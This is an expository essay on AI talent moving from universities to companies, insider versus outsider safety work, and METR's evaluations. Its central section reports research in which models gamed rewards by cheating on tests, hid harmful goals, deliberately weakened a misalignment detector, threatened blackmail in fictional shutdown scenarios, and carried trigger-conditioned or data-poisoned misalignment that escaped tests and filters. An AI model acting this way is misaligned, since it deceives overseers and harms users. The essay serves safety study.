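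In a rough count, The Atlantic found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). The departments in CRA's survey alone employ about 3,600 tenure-track professors, so this is not yet a mass departure. But the companies are hiring from the top of the field, and some losses may not appear in the statistics for years because the professors are officially on leave. Gonzalez expects most of his colleagues who are on leave at AI companies to stay there.

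### Pay and the 2025 hiring contest

The best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. At universities, pay for the top 1% rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap grew about fivefold, to $1.5 million. Akcigit and colleagues say their industry figures are somewhat too low because they leave out unexercised stock options and capital gains.

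Offers went far beyond this in 2025, when Meta set up its Superintelligence Labs and tried to recruit leading researchers from its rivals. It reportedly offered $250 million over four years to one researcher, who had co-founded a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers (Schneier, 2026, *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*). That is ten times what Harvard is considering spending to double its AI computing capacity. Companies also spent billions on "reverse acquihires", in which they hire a start-up's best staff without buying the start-up.

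An offer this large is weak evidence of what most researchers earn, and money did not decide the contest for talent. A year later, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 wrote in *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) that Anthropic had assembled a comparable team with far less effort. Anthropic had hired Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold at Google DeepMind. By then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was warning his staff that more and more recruits were coming for the money and not the mission.

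When Meta hires from OpenAI, the total number of researchers at AI companies doesn't change, so most of this contest probably had little effect on the date of AGI. Hiring from universities does increase the total, but perhaps not by much. If the four companies in The Atlantic's count employed 8,000 researchers (an invented number), 80 professors would be 1% of them. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, the professors would speed it up by about four days a year. The effect could be larger if they are much better than the average researcher, or smaller if the companies are short of chips rather than people.

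For many academics, the research conditions matter at least as much as the pay. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined DeepMind, said she needed data, compute and a budget to do safety research on frontier models. Gonzalez said it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and return to a university to work with graduate students who have little equipment.

### What the public loses

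Researchers who move to companies publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who went to industry with others of the same age and field who moved to another university in the same year. Three years later, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers than the comparison group. They took out several times as many patents, but patenting was rare to begin with, and their chance of getting any patent in a year rose by only six percentage points.

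Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied how companies find AI researchers. They compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar authors whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to a top technology firm by two to six percentage points over the next one to three years. They estimate that such moves reduce the number of publicly available AI papers by about 1,000 a year, and papers in the rest of computer science by another 2,000. A small group that publishes a successful paper therefore also makes its author more visible to companies that might hire them.

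Both studies use data that end by 2021, and companies have since become more secretive. It is hard to tell whether researchers' moves to companies speed up or slow down progress toward AGI. A researcher with more compute may find better methods, but if the company keeps them secret, its rivals don't benefit. Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college, warns that as top researchers move to companies that build closed models, the West will become less able to compete with China in open models. One of Koyejo's doctoral students developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model, before Koyejo left for Meta.

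### Why some academics stay

Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas watched friends and colleagues leave both institutions. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), they argue that knowledge of the most advanced AI is becoming concentrated in a few companies, and that society needs people outside them who understand the technology well enough to govern it.

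Others stay to teach. A New York University academic who had received "many" offers from industry told Fortune, in *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), that a responsible future for AI depends on first educating the people who will build and study it. Before ChatGPT, he might have been able to accept an offer and keep training students, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta often let established professors hold a part-time university post while doing research at the company.

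Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, says she worries about losing faculty (The News International, *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI*, 2026). Universities cannot match what the companies pay, and *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* argues that they should not try, even if billionaires offer to fund the attempt. It recommends that they compete by staying committed to work in the public interest. That will keep people like Chandar and Frazier, but it does not help someone in Dragan's position, who cannot do the research she wants without the company's models.

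### The argument over joining a developer

People who want to make AGI safer disagree about whether to work at a frontier developer. Insiders can study models before release and see unpublished results, including failures. They also know which safety techniques the company already uses, and they can put a new one into its products themselves.

Researchers at AI companies also have far more compute than those at universities. In one scenario that safety researchers discuss, 10 to 30 safety-minded employees direct about 3% of a reluctant company's compute. These numbers are hypothetical, but 3% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would be about 52,000 H100-equivalents, roughly fifty times the size of Harvard's cluster.

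One guess, published in a 2026 essay on the web forum LessWrong, is that insiders are 3 to 100 times as productive as outsiders at reducing the risks from their own company. Nobody has measured this. The guess also covers only one company's risks, while an outsider can publish results that every company can use. A simple model shows how much this matters. If a year of outside work has a value of 1, then

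value of a year inside = k × w + b × (1 − w)

Here w is the share of the total risk that comes from the insider's company. A year of her work inside reduces that company's risk k times as much as a year outside would, and helps the other companies b times as much.

If five companies are equally dangerous, w is 0.2. An insider whose work never leaves the company (b = 0) then has to be more than five times as productive as she would be outside to make joining worthwhile. Across the guessed range, a year inside is worth between 0.6 (k = 3) and 20 (k = 100) years outside. If the company lets her publish enough to give its rivals half the benefit (b = 0.5), a year inside is worth as much as a year outside even at k = 3. The guessed range is too wide to show whether joining is worthwhile, and a company's policy on publishing safety research could matter as much as its compute.

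The model's estimate holds only if nobody else would have done the work. If the company's second choice would have achieved 80% as much, hiring the researcher adds only a fifth of the value above. The same correction applies to an outside job, but it may be smaller if she would have chosen to work on a neglected topic.

Outsiders are also easier to believe. A government that wants to know whether a model is dangerous has reason to doubt people who own shares in the company that made it. Even an association with a company can hurt an expert's credibility, as happened when officials dismissed one of Anthropic's experts in the Fable 5 dispute. The economists whom Google and Anthropic have hired from Chicago, Stanford and Virginia since May face a similar problem. They will research AI and jobs for decision-makers, and Tiku reports that some observers worry company backing may influence their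 approach.

Insiders can lose the freedom to criticise as well. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign, and OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists reported it. Outsiders can also feel pressure to keep quiet. Akash writes in *Akash's Shortform* that many people in AI safety hope to work for a developer one day and believe, correctly in his view, that a reputation for criticising the companies would end their chances. People who have decided never to apply can criticise the companies more freely.

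Some critics advise against joining a frontier developer in any role. They argue that these companies mainly produce research that brings AGI closer, and that none of them is on course to make AGI safe. Defenders of joining reply that the companies will build AGI anyway, and are unlikely to build it safely without safety researchers. Who is right depends partly on the job. Training more capable models probably does bring AGI slightly closer, but testing them for deception may not. It also depends on whether safety research can succeed in the time available, as the model above assumes.

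*Let's have more partial insiders* proposes an option between staying at a university and joining an AI company, in which some outsiders get the same access to internal models and information that employees have. Developers already restrict what different employees can see, so they have some of the systems this would require. An outsider with this access could keep her independence and lose less productivity by staying outside the company, though the company could withdraw the access if it disliked her conclusions.

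### What scarce employees can change

Developers depend on people who are very hard to replace. *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist's essay published by Brookings, repeats one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number is hearsay, and it was dated when the essay appeared in early 2025. But the offers Meta made later that year suggest the companies saw such people as scarce. Employees who can leave for a competitor within days have more power over their managers than most workers do.

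OpenAI's employees used their power to leave in November 2023. On the 17th, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered to hire the staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move there unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. He was back within five days, and most of the directors left.

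Investors, including Microsoft, also wanted Altman back, so the board might have given way without the letter. But it would probably have held out longer, because a company can survive angry investors more easily than the loss of nearly all its staff. The employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell some of their shares at a high valuation. Their threat worked because almost everyone made the same simple demand and already had somewhere else to go.

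The staff overruled the nonprofit board, which existed partly to restrain the company if its commercial interests conflicted with its mission, so the outcome did not obviously make AGI safer.

A few employees who want more caution are in a much weaker position. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, resigned, saying the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. The company dissolved the team. The Brookings essay acknowledges that a single employee probably can't stop a release, that the leaders control the training budget, and that when people resign in protest, others with similar ideas replace them. It suggests that staff organise and ask for a seat on the board or a formal advisory council.

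Because these researchers are scarce, those who work at a developer are useful people for a small outside group to convince. If a paper persuades several of them, they can raise it with managers who would not have read it. They can probably win a minor change, such as an extra test before release, more easily than one that delays a product.

### Can AI agents replace missing staff?

A university group that cannot hire another researcher can now pay for AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a solution to a problem that had been open for decades. Their method finds the minimum spanning tree of a network in which every link has a numerical weight. This tree is the set of links that connects all the points with the lowest total weight. The method's running time grows only in proportion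 to the number of links. Computer scientists have had a method that scales this way since the 1990s, but it relies on random choices, which the new one avoids.

Three people wrote that the main ideas of their proof were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. Their own contribution was to verify, simplify and explain the proof, as Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, recounts in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). With access to a commercial model, they did what generations of specialists had not managed, though they still needed enough expertise to choose the problem and recognise a correct answer.

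Proofs suit such a group unusually well because they require no large experiments. An agent might well have proposed Muon, but someone would still have had to test it in a large model. Agents can make up for a shortage of programmers and mathematicians but not of chips, so ten agents sharing four GPUs have to wait for them just as ten students would.

They also help the developers. Frazier cites OpenAI's estimate that agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day its median researcher works. If a group of three got the same help, it would have the output of

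3 × (1 + 3.1) = 12.3 people

A developer with 2,000 researchers (again an invented number) would have the output of 8,200, which is still 667 times the group's research labour, the same ratio as before either used agents. The group can finish projects that were previously too big for it, but its counterfactual effect may shrink, because anyone else who buys the same model could solve the same problem a few weeks later. Aaronson says that working with agents in this way is already standard.

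In practice, the developer's agents use models that are months ahead of those on sale, and the developer can run many more copies at once. This gap could widen if companies keep models that can do AI research for internal use. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected companies to release them, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government action. These are forecasts from a small sample, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part.

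The interviewees' most common reason was that a company would not want to strengthen its competitors. Another was that chips are scarce. One participant guessed that $100,000 of compute might produce research that would otherwise take $1 million in salaries. If that is right, a university group with a $100,000 grant could get the work of five people at $200,000 each. But the developer would have good reason to use the chips for its own research, or to charge the group nearly $1 million for them. Interviewees who expected public release replied that companies need revenue to pay for their next models and cannot afford to hold back a product while rivals sell theirs.

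A group that relies on a developer's agents can also lose them without warning, as users of Fable 5 did in June. Open-weight models avoid this risk, but they are weaker, and the largest need more hardware than most academics have. Kimi K2's trillion parameters take up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits each, which is more than the 320 gigabytes of memory on four H100s.

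## A safety finding by a small group: emergent misalignment

A small group can also find flaws in a developer's model by renting access to it. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that training GPT-4o, which then ran most versions of ChatGPT, on 6,000 examples of faulty code had made it praise Nazis and suggest poisoning a husband. They called this emergent misalignment. An AI system is misaligned if it does not act on the values and goals its developers intended. OpenAI published its own study of the effect four months later, and Anthropic has since said that it uses a related safeguard when it trains Claude.

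### An accidental discovery

Evans left Oxford in 2022 to start Truthful AI, a small nonprofit in Berkeley. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the group was studying whether language models can describe their own behaviour. It took the finished GPT-4o model and trained it further on a small, specialised dataset, a process called fine-tuning. In one experiment, the examples showed people choosing a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $50. The resulting model described its approach to decisions as "bold", although the data never mentioned risk.

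The group then fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Each example paired a request, such as one for a function to copy a file, with code that a hacker could exploit, and nothing in the data pointed out the flaw. When asked to rate the security of its code out of 100, the fine-tuned model answered 15. It rated its own alignment at 40. Betley's wife, Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist at the Warsaw University of Technology, suggested asking it for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give. But when the researchers asked harmless questions, the model wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and it advised a user who had had enough of her husband to bake him muffins with antifreeze.

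None of this required special access. OpenAI lets customers upload examples and use the resulting model, though they never receive its weights. The group also used open-weight models. If each example ran to 400 tokens and OpenAI charged $25 per million tokens (round numbers for illustration), one training run would have cost

6,000 × 400 × $25 ÷ 1,000,000 = $60

Repeated runs, comparison datasets and thousands of test answers would have multiplied that, but the researchers' wages almost certainly cost more.

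### The tests and the controls

In the main test, the group asked GPT-4o eight open-ended questions, such as which historical figures it would invite to dinner, and a second model scored the answers. GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers before it was trained on insecure code, but did so 20% of the time afterwards. The group had picked these questions partly because they brought out the bad behaviour, so the 5.9% rate on a larger set of questions chosen in advance is a fairer measure of how far the problem spread.

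| Model trained on insecure code | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% on the eight questions, 5.9% on the larger set |
| GPT-4.1 | perhaps 60% on the eight questions |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | less often than GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o mini | none, unless the question asked for code |
| Open models such as Qwen and Llama | generally much less often than GPT-4o |

Evans gave the GPT-4.1 figure from memory in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2025). He suspects that weaker models are less affected because they don't understand what is wrong with the code. To see that the code is malicious, a model has to notice the flaw and realise that a novice might use the code without knowing about it.

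To find the cause, the group changed one feature of the data at a time. When it kept the requests but made the code secure, the misalignment fell to 1 or 2% at most, so training on code was not enough to cause it. The misalignment also largely disappeared when the assistant's insecure responses stayed the same but the user had asked for insecure code, for example for a computer security class. Evans concluded that "intention matters, not just the code", as The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports.

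The group also compared its insecure-code model with a jailbroken GPT-4o, which the group had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The jailbroken model would explain how to build a bomb but rarely gave malicious answers when asked about its wishes. The insecure-code model mostly refused the bomb question but gave far more malicious answers to other questions, so the group had not simply rediscovered a known way to weaken safeguards.

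In a further experiment, the training data contained insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. The resulting model gave misaligned answers only when the request contained the trigger, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

### Why researchers did not expect it

Before publishing, the group ran a small survey of AI and safety researchers, who did not predict the result. Fine-tuning on a narrow task was supposed to teach only that task. The dataset was tiny compared with the text GPT-4o had first learned from, and it contained nothing about Nazis or enslaving people.

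Evans's explanation starts from the fact that a language model can imitate many characters, because its pretraining text contains so many. The helpful assistant is one of them. Training on insecure code rewards any change that makes such code more likely, and there are at least two: the assistant could become malicious in general, or malicious only when writing code. An analogy with Bayes' rule shows why the general change might win:

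odds after training = odds before training × (probability of the data if generally malicious ÷ probability of the data if malicious only in code)

Suppose the pretraining text makes a generally malicious character 100 times as likely as one who is kind and honest except when programming. Both characters would write the same insecure code, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds stay at 100 to 1. These numbers are invented, and neural networks do not carry out this calculation explicitly. Evans says nobody has a full explanation.

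Some people in AI safety thought the result was good news, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is usually among the most pessimistic. If a model learns bad traits together, it might learn good ones together too, so a little training in good behaviour could make it good in general. Evans was wary of relying on this because a model might learn to be malicious only in ways that people would not notice. He later added that developers need extreme reliability, because if a billion people use a model and one in a thousand meets seriously misaligned behaviour, a million people are affected.

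The group found emergent misalignment by accident while studying something else. Evans did not think it was hard to find, and he believes the original GPT-4 might have shown it. Yet nobody had reported it, including OpenAI, which had full access to the model. It seems plausible that without this group the effect would have stayed unknown for another year or more, though there is no rival discovery to compare with.

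### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI published the first detailed account of what happens inside an affected model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) credited Betley's group with the discovery and showed that the effect extends beyond code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with 6,000 examples for each. All of these datasets caused more misalignment than the insecure code did. Using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers also produced the effect. That model's written reasoning sometimes included statements that it was adopting a "bad boy" persona.

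The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million separate features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. They compared each feature's activity before and after the harmful fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. Then they strengthened these features one at a time in the original GPT-4o to see which produced misaligned answers, and weakened them in the misaligned models to see whether the answers improved.

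Ten features had a strong effect in both directions. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Its activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. It also gave an early warning, since it was already more active when 5% of the training data was bad. The usual test questions showed no misalignment until that share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject.

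The damage seemed easy to repair. Training the misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Wang and colleagues advised developers to take particular care that the data used near the end of training is correct.

OpenAI's customers cannot see a model's internal activity, so Truthful AI could not have studied it in GPT-4o. Outside researchers can study it in open-weight models, and several have. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in the internal activity of one Alibaba model before any harmful training. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that a shift towards darker characters only partly explains emergent misalignment.

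In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the text behind these features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. A developer is therefore unlikely to cause the problem just by leaving some unpleasant stories in its data. Examples of the assistant itself behaving badly are more dangerous.

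### Anthropic's work on cheating

Insecure code was a contrived choice, since no developer would deliberately train a model on it. Anthropic studied reward hacking, a problem developers do have, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, for instance by making a program pass its tests without working. In the experiment, described in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to consider harmful goals and hide them. When asked to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment.

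Ordinary training on human preferences fixed only part of this. The model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when programming. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed worked better, sharply reducing its other bad behaviour. Strict warnings against cheating made that other behaviour worse.

This remedy, called inoculation prompting, resembles Betley's control in which the user asked for insecure code. If the instructions permit a behaviour, the model can learn it without taking on a deceptive character. The developer removes the permission after training. Two papers from October 2025 share the name. The one subtitled *Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* suggests that the instruction brings the model's existing behaviour closer to the training data, so there is less pressure for the model to change more generally.

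The other *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that inoculation requires developers to know the unwanted behaviour in advance, and that the protection may weaken as training goes on. It also found that one inoculated model cheated more than an ordinary one when told to cheat. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports that none of the prompts its author tried gave a clean reduction on a more realistic set of cheating examples.

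### Misalignment that tests and filters miss

In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Evans's group trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. This reduced the misalignment, but some came back when the model's instructions concerned coding. OpenAI's cure with 120 examples may therefore have hidden part of the problem, because OpenAI's main test questions did not resemble the original training data. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes the same weakness in inoculation, where a prompt similar in form to the training prompt can bring back the bad behaviour even if its meaning is the opposite.

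In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans described a model his group trained on recipes. Most were normal, but every fish or seafood dish contained a poisonous ingredient. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. An ordinary safety test could miss this behavior because it is unlikely to include many questions about the sea.

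Screening the data can fail too. The group fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as his favourite music. No single fact identified him, but the model took on his name and politics. In another experiment, a model trained to like owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, provided both had started from the same base model. According to Anthropic's account of that work, filtering may be unable to stop such transmission even in principle, because the signal is in subtle statistical patterns.

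### What changed in released models

The finding clearly changed what researchers work on. OpenAI and Anthropic both assigned staff to it, and academic groups were still publishing explanations of it in the summer of 2026. An effect on the models people use is much harder to show.

The best evidence is Anthropic's statement, reported by The Decoder, that it already uses inoculation when training Claude, as a backstop in case cheating goes undetected. Truthful AI deserves some of the credit, since its control experiment had shown that permission matters, but Anthropic's researchers made the idea usable in reinforcement learning. Nobody outside the company can tell how much safer it has made Claude. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a later experiment with a model trained to cheat, still recommends inoculation only alongside close checks of training environments and transcripts.

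Anthropic has documented larger changes, but it attributes them to its own tests, in which its models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios where they faced being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant declined to misbehave cut the rate of bad behaviour in such scenarios only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the assistant's ethical reasons cut it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised a user facing a dilemma, worked equally well. Anthropic has used such methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

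Kutasov and colleagues credit an audit of Claude Opus 4 for these methods, so the methods are weak evidence of the influence of Betley's study, even though they also rely on the idea that a model learns a character and not just a list of actions. Kutasov and colleagues also say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat. OpenAI's advice about late training data is even weaker evidence, because advice in a paper does not show that the company changed its own practice.

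### What the group could not do

Truthful AI could show that a kind of training was dangerous, but it could not check whether any developer was training its models that way. Only Anthropic could see which of its programming tasks allowed cheating. Evans has worked with the company on methods for measuring a model's character, but he told 80,000 Hours that he knows only what is public about whether Anthropic uses them.

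The group could not test unreleased models either. Developers use "helpful-only" versions, which answer even dangerous questions, to measure what a model could do without safeguards and to help evaluate and build the next generation. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o sometimes recommended suicide without prompting, which the company had not known. Evans says that Anthropic's helpful-only models also turned out to be somewhat misaligned. An outsider could not have found these faults without access to the models.

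The group also could not require anyone to fix the problem. The Commerce Department got new safeguards for Fable 5 within weeks because it could keep the model off the market. OpenAI could have ignored Betley's paper, or stopped selling access to fine-tuning. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities are generally finding it harder to examine, reproduce or contest the companies' models.

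Publishing the code and data partly made up for this. Anyone could repeat the experiment, and researchers at Imperial College London soon found datasets that made models with as few as 14 billion parameters give misaligned answers 40% of the time. A developer could not easily dismiss a result that other groups could reproduce.

### Does safety research speed up AGI?

Some critics think safety research does more harm than good because it also helps companies build more capable systems. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano and others developed the method partly as a step towards aligning advanced AI, but it also helped turn language models into products such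 as ChatGPT.

Christiano defended the work in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF had so far contributed little to companies' revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted it anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought that holding back useful products would only make later progress faster. He had helped invent the method, so he was not a neutral judge, but each of these claims can be examined separately.

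The claim about imitation is plausible, and s1 later showed how much a model can learn from a thousand examples. But someone has to produce good answers to imitate, and this becomes harder as tasks get more difficult. ChatGPT's success also drew enormous investment into AI. If RLHF made ChatGPT even slightly more likely to succeed when it did, its effect on spending could have been larger than its direct effect on revenue.

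The claim that companies would have found RLHF themselves is easier to accept, since they had strong commercial reasons to look for it. But it weakens the case for the research as well as the case against it. If others would have developed the method a year later, Christiano and his colleagues are responsible for only a year of the acceleration and only a year of whatever safety the method brought.

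The argument about stored-up progress depends on manufacturers continuing to build chips while AI products are held back, so that developers later have a large stock to use at once. Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, objects that Nvidia produces more chips because the developers order them. He is at least partly right, because OpenAI and Anthropic are now among the largest users of AI chips. A slower market for AI would probably mean fewer chips, so some of the delay would last.

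Ellen's case against safety research inside AI companies goes beyond RLHF. He argues that tools for inspecting and aligning models help turn them into products, that research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them, and that a reputation for safety helps companies recruit idealistic engineers and win over politicians. He also believes that safety methods can never catch up with systems that keep growing more complex. If he is right, this research has no safety benefit to offset the harm of speeding up AI development. The repeated failures of cures for emergent misalignment give his view some support, but those cures did reduce the bad behaviour, and incomplete protection may still prevent some accidents.

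A staff member at 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers and lists jobs at AI companies, told Ellen that safety research at those companies can be among the best options for some people. The organisation says in its published advice that much of the work that makes models more useful probably does not make them more dangerous. Ellen asked for evidence of this, but the discussion produced none. Ellen's own claim that the harm outweighs the benefit is also unmeasured.

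Emergent misalignment makes a better case for safety research than RLHF does. The discovery did not make training cheaper, so it saves no time in the formula used for Muon. It could have sped up AI development indirectly, since inoculation may let a developer keep using tasks that allow cheating instead of stopping to fix them. It also gave developers a reason to spend time checking data and testing models that they might otherwise have spent on new abilities. Both effects are probably small.

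The study could also help attackers. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could sabotage a model with training data that look harmless but are subtly wrong. But people who can fine-tune a model could already make it malicious by training it on openly hateful text, and developers cannot screen for a subtler attack they don't know about.

Companies try to improve their products whether or not safety researchers help, but they have less reason to look for faults that customers have not noticed. So a small group that wants to make AGI safer without bringing it closer has a better chance with work like Betley's than with a method that every company would soon want anyway.

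## An independent evaluator: METR

Truthful AI could test only the models that OpenAI sold to the public. METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and checks developers' claims about safety, has persuaded companies to show it much more. Since October 2026, six of its staff have had almost the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as the company's own risk team. METR cannot compel companies to act, so its influence depends on what they let it see and who acts on what it publishes.

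### Origin, funding and access

According to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, Beth Barnes founded ARC Evals in 2022 as part of the Alignment Research Center, and it became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in 2023. METR's website lists 27 technical and six operations staff, plus leaders and policy staff, so it is near the upper limit of what counts as a small group.

Donors fund most of METR's work. METR says they include the Audacious Project, several foundations and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that also tests models. The European AI Office pays METR a smaller amount for technical advice. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. Less than a year earlier, METR (2025) was seeking about $5 million for each of its three lines of work. Even so, $71 million equals only about half a day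 of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026.

METR takes no money from AI companies or from employees of frontier developers, but companies let it use their models for free. When METR still accepted donations from some employees, Barnes wrote on a web forum (as elizabethbarnes) that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She also said that AI companies' pay made it harder for METR to hire. Some researchers turn that pay down. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains that he was moving to METR because competition pushes every developer to spend too little on safety.

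Companies have given METR more access over time. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted draft, answered questions in writing and allowed interviews. In early 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot study of the agents developers use internally, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access and called on other developers to offer the same. The arrangement with METR began on 15 October. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that it includes company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic has no veto over publication of the team's risk analysis. This is close to the "partial insider" role that some people had proposed for safety researchers who do not want to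 join a company.

### How to calculate a time horizon

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, describes how long a task an AI agent can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR first pays people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, with bonuses for speed or success. Some give up, submit a wrong answer or run out of time after eight hours. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed, one in 30 minutes and the other in 120, the length is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes.

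AI agents then attempt the same tasks. Most agents succeed more often on short tasks than on long ones, and METR fits a smooth curve to each agent's results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. Suppose, for illustration, that h is 60 minutes and β is 1. The agent would then complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Someone who needs an 80% success rate should therefore plan around 15-minute tasks rather than hour-long ones.

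In 2025 METR reported results for models going back to 2019. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and reached 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). That is about two and a half doublings, or one every three and a half months.

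In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and recalculated the trend. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the estimate for the whole period hardly changed.

The latest update, in November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement than on programming, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models had to design new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

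### Criticisms of the measure

A time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, and only of tasks like those METR chose. Many people misread it as the time an agent can work alone. An agent with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes, or fail at a quick one that needs knowledge it lacks.

A computer can score most of those tasks, which may make the agents look more capable than they are. METR itself found evidence of this in a study summarised in its *Notes*, in which the people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed automatic tests. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the November update's more creative tasks, was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended work.

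The human times are a problem too. Because METR averages only the successful attempts, a task that most people fail can look shorter than it is if the few who solve it are unusually fast. The eight-hour limit also makes long tasks look shorter than they are.

A more practical difficulty is that METR keeps running out of hard tasks. If an agent succeeds at nearly everything, the 50% point lies beyond the longest task in the set, and a small change in the fitted curve can move it by many hours. In January, METR already had few tasks that the newest models failed. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged from this and other evidence that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

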